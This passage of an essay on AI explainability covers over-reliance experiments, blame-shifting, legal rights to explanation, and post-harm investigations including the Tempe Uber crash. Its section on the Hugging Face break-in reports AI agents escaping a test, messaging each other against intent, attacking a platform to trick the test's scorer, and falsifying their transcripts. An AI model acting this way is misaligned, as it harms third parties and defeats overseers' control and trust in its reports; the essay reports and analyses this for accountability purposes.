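The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and did no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

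These results are encouraging, but the highlighted path did not explain a model as SHAP or circuit tracing does, because there was no model behind it. The path helped because people could check it against the maze, which contained the right answer, whereas a sepsis patient's record does not contain the answer in this way. The nearest equivalent would be a note beside the woman's score of 22 such as "no infection suspected so far", which a nurse could check at the bedside. To write that note, the designers would need both model-level knowledge that the network relied on antibiotic orders and domain-causal knowledge of what those orders mean in a hospital.

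Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of doing this against two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Making people think reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Buijsman also cites a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance and improved performance. It is unclear how long such effects last. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested these measures within single sessions, whereas a nurse may use the same alarm for years.

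### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart of feature weights but may be harder to doubt. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent.

In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the model's answers whether these were right or wrong, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research. People over-relied less when the model cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies. The review also covers *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested three ways to reduce over-reliance. All three worked in some conditions, but they generally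 did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, and some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

The newest results are not much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment published in November, adding explanations in ordinary language improved participants' decisions about whether to rely on the AI by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice only 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance.

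Letting people see the evidence behind an answer may be more promising, though the findings so far are hard to interpret. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the model's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. But the evidence may not have caused the distrust. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that people check the evidence because they are already suspicious.

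Buijsman cites one experiment with a more favourable result, in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after its answers became less accurate. Training people to use a model is not a dependable solution either. Buijsman also describes a 2023 experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on business problems it handled badly did worse than consultants without it, and those who had received brief training did worst.

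Herbert also shares the bias that an explanation of April's ranking is supposed to reveal. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Herbert would therefore be least likely to study the explanation when the system had the same bias as he did.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

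Buijsman does not conclude that hospitals and firms should stop using opaque AI. What people must be able to explain is the final decision, and they can do this without understanding the AI if its output is not itself the decision or a recommendation about it. Buijsman gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, but does not estimate the patient's risk. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis by the results of tests they understand.
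- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI examined each mammogram independently, and a flag from either led to further examination. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did and saved work.
- A health insurer's AI approves straightforward claims automatically. Employees assess all the others without its help, so whoever rejects a claim can give their own reasons.

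*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related proposal, that AI should offer evidence for and against the options a person is considering instead of recommending one.

This is a sensible response to the experiments, because it does not require anyone to judge whether an opaque recommendation is right. It would also help Herbert, who could assess the applicants himself before seeing any ranking. But it works best when someone makes a decision. When the alarm did not go off for the woman with the kidney infection, nobody looked, so no nurse ever decided to leave her untreated. A system that suggests tests could fail her in the same way by not suggesting the one she needed. Buijsman's proposal assumes that doctors would still be skilled enough to think of that test themselves.

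Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, even though people sometimes rely on it too much or too little, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to replace it with a less accurate system that people can explain. A hospital could find out whether an opaque system leads to better results by running the kind of trial London recommended.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who oversees a system may get the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the operator closest to an accident absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the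 pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The nurse who works with the sepsis alarm is in a similar position. If four out of five alerts are false, she has to keep responding to them while also noticing the patients the alarm misses. The designers and the hospital determined how many alerts are false and how much time she has, but the name on the chart is hers if a patient dies.

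Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can make this kind of shift worse. They focus mainly on two other targets of blame, the algorithm and the people it makes decisions about.

The argument about the algorithm starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons for which someone acted. A system that appears to give reasons may therefore seem a fitting target for blame. It may also seem more capable and more deliberate, and psychologists have found that people put more blame on agents who seem that way. The argument about people affected by decisions is that explanations can make them seem to have control. When a bank tells an applicant what would have got her the loan, she seems to have had control over the result, even if she could not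 have changed anything. Designers could exploit both impressions to draw attention away from their own choices.

Lima and colleagues say much less about users such as the nurse, but they note that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are close to the harmful decision. Their argument about control seems to apply to her at least as well as to the applicant. If the alarm had displayed "no antibiotics ordered" next to the score, the hospital could say she had the relevant facts and should have seen the problem. Yet in most of the experiments, explanations did little to help people catch errors. An explanation could therefore make the nurse look more responsible without making her better able to prevent the harm.

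The evidence that explanations shift blame is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments on whom ordinary people blame when algorithms cause harm. In one, people blamed algorithms that made life-or-death choices in moral dilemmas. In another, they blamed AI systems described as autonomous about as much as they blamed humans. In a third, they blamed algorithms and judges about equally for bail decisions. These experiments show that people are willing to blame a machine, which could leave less blame for its makers. But Lima and colleagues present them as evidence about algorithms in general, whether or not they give explanations, and infer the additional effect of explanations from theories of blame.

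A more direct test would show mock jurors the same accident with and without an explanation on the screen, then ask how much blame and compensation they would assign to each party. The result is hard to predict, though an explanation showing that a hiring system had marked an applicant down for her race would probably make jurors angrier at the company that built it.

Although courts could hold designers liable whatever the public thinks, Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion still influences regulation, and that laws which conflict with it may discourage people from adopting useful systems. They recommend choosing readable models over post-hoc explanations, recording who made each important choice, and testing explanations on the people who will use them. They also want binding rules because they doubt that designers will accept enough responsibility voluntarily.

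Tests on users would make it harder for designers to shift the blame. Before release, the designers could give nurses a set of real cases that include known errors by the alarm and count how many the nurses catch, with and without explanations. If the nurses caught only four in ten, the designers would know that nurses miss most errors, and could hardly tell the woman's family that the nurse should have caught the error in her case.

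## What a person affected by a decision must be told

People whom a system scores, ranks or refuses usually learn of the decision after it takes effect, often in a short letter, whereas a nurse or manager who sees an explanation can act on it beforehand. The required contents of the letter depend on the country and on who made the decision. Understanding why these people are owed reasons makes the legal rules easier to judge.

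### The case for giving reasons

In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation based on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests to an institution and to pursue them within it. People need explanations for this both before and after a decision. A woman who wants a loan next year needs to know what the bank considers so that she can plan. If the bank refused her by mistake, she needs to know enough about the refusal to get it corrected.

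Lazar starts from power instead of the individual's interests. He thinks people who govern others must use their power for good ends, in the proper way and with the right to do so, and that the governed must be able to check this. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter wardens by secret lottery and keeps no record. None of the wardens can prove they were appointed, so Lazar doubts that their orders give anyone a reason to obey.

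On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to do so when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The scheme unlawfully averaged people's incomes, but a recipient could have followed the arithmetic in her letter without knowing that this was unlawful.

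Lazar also explains why people tolerate medicines that nobody understands. Trials can show that a drug works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. These conditions often don't hold when someone uses a computer system to exercise power. A bank, for instance, may profit from a cautious lending rule that refuses many people who would have repaid.

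The two arguments require different kinds of explanation, and neither kind can replace the other. An applicant would not learn from a public report showing that a bank's model is lawful that the bank had recorded her debts wrongly. But people may also miss a pattern even when every individual letter is accurate. In the American care programme that ranked patients by cost, each Black patient could have received a true account of her own score without learning that equally ill white patients scored higher.

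### Are human decision-makers any easier to understand?

A common objection is that people are opaque too. A loan officer cannot report what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations. If society accepts her decisions anyway, it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, puts humans in the same class as neural networks, as systems whose workings nobody can follow step by step. He points out that people still assess each other's decisions by talking about beliefs and aims. A judge might say that she gave a light sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was sorry. Others can discuss whether those were good reasons without knowing any neuroscience. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation of a machine's decision, if it also tracks how the system behaves, is often enough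 to judge whether the decision was justified.

Lazar replies to the objection in another way. Institutions explain decisions by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave, whether they treated like cases alike and whether the decision-maker had the authority to decide. None of this requires access to anyone's private motives, and Lazar thinks organisations using algorithms could provide it too.

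Both answers are good reasons not to demand a full account of a network's calculations. But a loan officer who gives a reason also commits herself to it. The applicant can ask a further question, appeal, or complain if the officer ignores the same reason in the next case. A software-generated explanation of a model commits nobody unless the bank adopts it as its own reason. One advantage of the model is that the bank can correct the applicant's record and run the model again, whereas the officer cannot forget what she first thought.

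### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

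Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that the rest was a trade secret. Yet the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

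An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give the woman it had scored her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The Court of Justice, however, held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court also ruled that an organisation must explain even a complicated system.

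"Procedure" here means how the agency turned a person's data into a score, so the right mostly requires model-level interpretability. It does not mean the matters that procedural interpretability covers, such as how the agency tested its system or who approved it. The agency also did not have to show that any of the woman's characteristics would cause her to miss payments. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the model-level requirement more plainly than one passage of the judgment, which requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The press release adds "and how they have been used".

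The word "actually" matters most for opaque models. It seems to exclude explanations like that of Babic and Cohen's imaginary court clerk, who guessed at the judge's reasons from a pattern in the decisions. A bank that explains its network through a second, simpler model may have the same problem. The court did suggest that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A bank can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, even for an opaque model. But the court said only "could", so such an explanation may not be enough in every case.

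The court did not adopt the expert's list, and it left the woman with no general means of checking the explanation herself. She can check her personal data under another part of Article 15. The agency must give any information that it considers a trade secret, or that concerns other people, to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret.

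This arrangement is sensible because an authority can have experts run the model, while most applicants would gain little from a formula. It is less helpful to someone who never complains. Organisations will probably give most of their explanations to people who cannot tell whether those explanations are true.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when no human plays a real part in the decision. The Court of Justice broadened its coverage in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right still does not cover a decision like April's if Herbert reads the ranking and then makes up his own mind.

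Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision that relied on the output of a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She can ask for a clear explanation of what part the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

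The deployer could often comply without a model-level explanation. If Herbert had rejected April for reasons of his own, he could give those reasons and say how much attention he had paid to the ranking. Buijsman similarly concludes that people have to be able to explain the final decision, rather than the AI. But if Herbert had simply followed the ranking, the grounds for the ranking would be the main elements of his decision, and he would need the designers to tell him what they were. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, even where only the designer could produce the explanation.

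It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. In its July amendments, the European Union postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies now. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

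The transitional rules further weaken the right in Article 86. The exemption for systems already on the market protects both the firms that supply them and the firms that use them. Every credit model in use today will qualify until its design changes significantly. If a bank refuses an applicant credit in 2026, she could cite Article 86, but the bank would have a strong argument that its model is exempt, and she would do better to rely on the GDPR. The exemption could continue after 2027 if the bank keeps the same model.

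Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, wants it interpreted generously. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86's words "clear and meaningful" support this, though no court has yet decided how much detail they require.

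The woman with the kidney infection would probably get little from either right. The alarm did not go off, so it is hard to identify a decision anyone made about her. The Act's list includes systems for emergency patient triage, but it is debatable whether a sepsis alarm is one. She could still ask the hospital for her scores, because they are her personal data.

### Explaining an outcome and explaining a process

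The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes two kinds of explanation in its guidance. An outcome-based explanation covers what happened in one person's case and why. A process-based explanation covers how the organisation designed, tested and supervised the system. Outcome-based explanations usually require model-level interpretability, while process-based explanations usually require procedural interpretability.

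The ICO's *Task 1* advises organisations to plan both from the start, to give priority to explaining the rationale for a decision and who is responsible for it, and then to add other subjects to suit the setting. A rejected job applicant is likely to want evidence that the system did not discriminate against her, while a patient needs evidence that a diagnostic system is safe and accurate. A hospital that uses AI to triage critically ill patients also has much more to explain than a luxury retailer that uses it to sort complaints, because the stakes are higher. This is guidance, not law, and it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions but kept a right to contest them.

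In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues for taking process-based explanations seriously, at least when governments use AI, even though they can seem like a poor substitute for reasons. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, which might be turning up to appointments on time, giving up alcohol or moving house. This advice would give parents more power over the outcome, but it would also give the state more power over them, because they could hardly refuse the changes and could not question whether the changes had anything to do with their child's safety.

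Pamuk proposes that officials justify the whole system instead of individual decisions, by explaining in ordinary language how it distributes benefits and burdens and why this meets standards that the public has set through politics. This would let citizens challenge the terms on which officials judge parents. But it would be of little use to a mother with a hearing next week, who needs to know what the officials believe about her. Pamuk makes a better case for adding system-level justifications than for replacing individual ones.

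### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but people refused credit have had a right to reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

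The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving a rejected credit applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, and it does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. But the lender must give the factors that actually lowered her score, even if she would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The reasons must therefore be faithful to how she was scored, much as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires.

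The commentary allows a lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for everyone who applied. It also accepts other methods that give similar results. Each average is a baseline, and in the earlier loan example, changing the baseline turned debt from the smaller reason into the larger one. This would matter little for a model with two inputs, because the lender could list both, but with 50 inputs the choice of baseline could determine which four the applicant hears about.

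The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this area, issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022 it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too opaque for them to identify the reasons easily. In 2023 it added that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if the real one was different. The Bureau has since changed direction and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the circulars may no longer reflect its view. But they only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons and have no exception for models that nobody can explain.

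### When the government decides

The US Constitution also forbids public bodies to take away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", which generally includes notice of the case against her and a chance to answer it. Courts have disagreed about what this requires when a decision relies on a secret algorithm.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen a COMPAS report rating the defendant, Eric Loomis, as likely to reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the report's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court ruled against him partly because he could check the answers and public records used in the report, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ruled that a risk score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how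 long. It also required such reports to include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about how COMPAS treats minorities.

The warnings are a form of procedural explanation addressed to the judge. Loomis could correct a wrong fact about his past, but he could not find out how much any fact had counted. If the weights were badly chosen, checking the facts would not have helped him.

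In 2017, a federal court in Texas ruled that a group of Houston teachers could take their due process claim against their school district to trial. The district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers could not reproduce their scores because the company would not reveal its formulas or code. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because doing so could change all the others. The judge accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but suggested that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The two sides settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

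The cases are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the Wisconsin court assumed that the score was one consideration among several, while a Houston teacher could have lost her job largely because of her score. Checking the inputs may be enough in the first situation but not in the second. But neither ruling creates a general right to an explanation, and the Houston judge never decided whether the district had violated the Constitution.

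Even a clear notice may fail to justify a decision in law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, examined explanations that Californian officials gave to applicants for food assistance and people already receiving it. They used a language model to translate the eligibility rules into formal logic, and a program to check whether the stated reason was compatible with the rules and the facts. They report that the program found legal faults in explanations that would seem reasonable to a reader. A decision with a faulty explanation may still be correct, because the person may be ineligible for a reason that the officials left out. All 50 cases came from appeals, so they do not show how common the problem is. They do illustrate that welfare applicants need to be given a legal rule and the facts that bring them under it, which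 none of the three kinds of interpretability guarantees.

### The patients who did not appeal

The UnitedHealth lawsuit shows what can happen when an organisation tells people what it decided but little about how. Cofone recounts for the Institute for Ethics in AI that nH Predict estimated how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Although the company called it a support tool, journalists found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. A US Senate inquiry found that refusals of this kind of care more than doubled after the system went live.

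According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed a refusal won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The families use this success rate to claim that the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, but it does not establish that, because the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. Nobody reviewed the other refusals, so it is unknown whether they were right.

These patients probably needed to know why their care was ending more than how the algorithm worked. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay but could not end someone's care based on that prediction alone. They had to consider the patient's own condition. An insurer ending someone's care should therefore have explained why that patient no longer needed nursing care, which is a domain-causal explanation. It should also have told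 the patient that a program had made the prediction and how to appeal.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal records that could show whether staff were free to disagree with the prediction. This procedural information matters because the families say the company had promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. Cofone stresses that the court ordered specific documents for specific parties and did not require the company to publish its source code. But the order came more than two years after the families sued, too late for any patient who needed care during an appeal.

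### Four notices for one refused loan

The applicant in the earlier loan example earned €24,000 and, according to the bank, owed €18,000. The model estimated her risk of not repaying at 0.90, and the bank refused everyone above 0.60. Suppose the bank's record is wrong because she repaid €12,000 of the debt last year and now owes only €6,000. With the correct debt, the model would estimate her risk at 0.56 and she would get the loan. For each set of rules, the table gives a short notice that might satisfy it, if they all applied to her.

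| Rules | What the notice might say |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A computer program decided your application. It used your income of €24,000 and your debts of €18,000 to estimate a 90 per cent risk that you would not repay. We refuse loans above 60 per cent. With debts of €4,000 and the same income, your risk would have been 50 per cent. |
| AI Act, Article 86, if an employee made the decision | A program estimated your risk of not repaying at 90 per cent. A loan officer considered this together with your application and refused it, mainly because of your debts. The officer was free to depart from the estimate. |
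| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | We refused your application because your income is too low for the amount you requested and your debts are too high for your income. |
| UK guidance, process-based part | Our credit risk team is responsible for the program. It tested the program on last year's loans, with separate results for men and women, and it reviews the results every six months. You can ask a member of the team to reconsider your case. |

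The GDPR notice is the most useful to her. She can see that €18,000 is wrong, have the bank correct the figure and demand that someone reconsider her application. The American notice tells her that her debts counted against her but not what the bank thought they were. If the bank used a credit agency's report, she can get a free copy and find the mistake there, but she may never discover a mistake in the bank's own records.

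The Article 86 notice instead lets her ask why the officer followed the estimate and how often officers depart from it. If they almost never do, she can argue that the program really made the decision and that she has the stronger rights in the GDPR. The process-based notice tells her whom to complain to, but it would not help her find the mistake. If she suspects that the bank treats women unfairly, she can also ask for the separate test results, although the guidance does not oblige the bank to provide them.

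If the record had been correct, she would have had less to contest. She could still tell the bank something the model did not consider, such as that she was about to start a better-paid job. But none of the notices would let her show that the limit of 0.60 was unreasonable, or that people with her income and debts usually repay. To show either, she would need other borrowers' records, which a bank will rarely disclose unless a regulator or court orders it to.

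## Finding cause, fault and liability after harm

People seeking answers after a death or serious injury often have more power to get information than a borrower who was refused a loan. Accident investigators can obtain a company's data, and courts can order it to produce documents. These powers don't make a neural network easier to interpret, but investigators have still found out a good deal about why AI systems caused harm.

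### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the system's record of the trip. The board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

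| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
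| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore never predicted that the woman would keep walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

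The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. After the wait, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

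A rough calculation shows how much difference immediate braking could have made. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would have taken

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The car could not have stopped in time within that limit. But if it had braked at the limit immediately, its speed at impact would have been

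√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 18 mph. This ignores the time brakes take to act and a second limit that Uber had set on how quickly the braking could build up, so the real reduction would have been smaller.

The NTSB also used tests of how a different design would have performed. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, and the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Both firms had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, in a track test by a British research centre, the same model of car either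 avoided a moving dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

None of this explained why the software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle. The NTSB did not answer that question and did not need to, because it reasoned that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, so Uber should have expected mistakes and prevented them from hurting anyone. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they sometimes encountered people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

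The records also helped investigators check what people told them. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had no record of this. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely used its cameras to check whether operators were following the rules.

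Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. She fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, though the evidence of her distraction was strong. Uber's decisions about braking and staffing were easy to understand, and a prosecutor could have relied on them without explaining the system's classifications, so opacity does not explain why Uber escaped charges.

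The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The woman's husband and daughter settled with Uber within weeks, so no court decided whether the company was liable to them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

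To find out why, the investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program. Hugging Face described the motive slightly differently. It thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

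METR based its conclusion about motive on what the agents wrote and did, not on an analysis of the networks' internals. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but it is better evidence when many agents give similar reasons and then act on them. Caution is also warranted because the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although METR found only minor cases. The investigators also had so much text to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI tools that were often unreliable.

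OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The inquiry therefore established much more about the agents than about OpenAI, and a court deciding whether OpenAI was at fault would need evidence about the company.

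California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

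California's claim concerns a kind of failure, in which agents escape from a test, and precautions against it, such as better isolation and monitoring, so the state does not have to show that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Greenblatt mentions OpenAI's account that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. This would help the state if OpenAI's staff knew about the boards at the time, but much less if they discovered them only after the attack.

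OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That may be a reasonable objection to suing only one company, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too.

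The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The state is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, mainly to make OpenAI change its practices. Someone who wanted compensation for an injury would normally have to sue for negligence or under product liability law, and would have to prove different things.

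### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. In a product liability case, she has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer may then have to pay even if it took all reasonable care.

For software, product liability claims often resemble negligence claims. American courts distinguish defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so complaints about AI usually concern its design or warnings. To prove a design defect in many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is close to the negligence question of what a careful designer would have done.

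Carelessness can be provable even when nobody can explain an output. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost $100,000 to test the sepsis alarm on patients without antibiotic orders and retrain it. If the fault seriously injures 20 patients a year and each injury costs $500,000, the expected annual loss is $10 million, a hundred times the cost of the precaution. (These figures are invented.)

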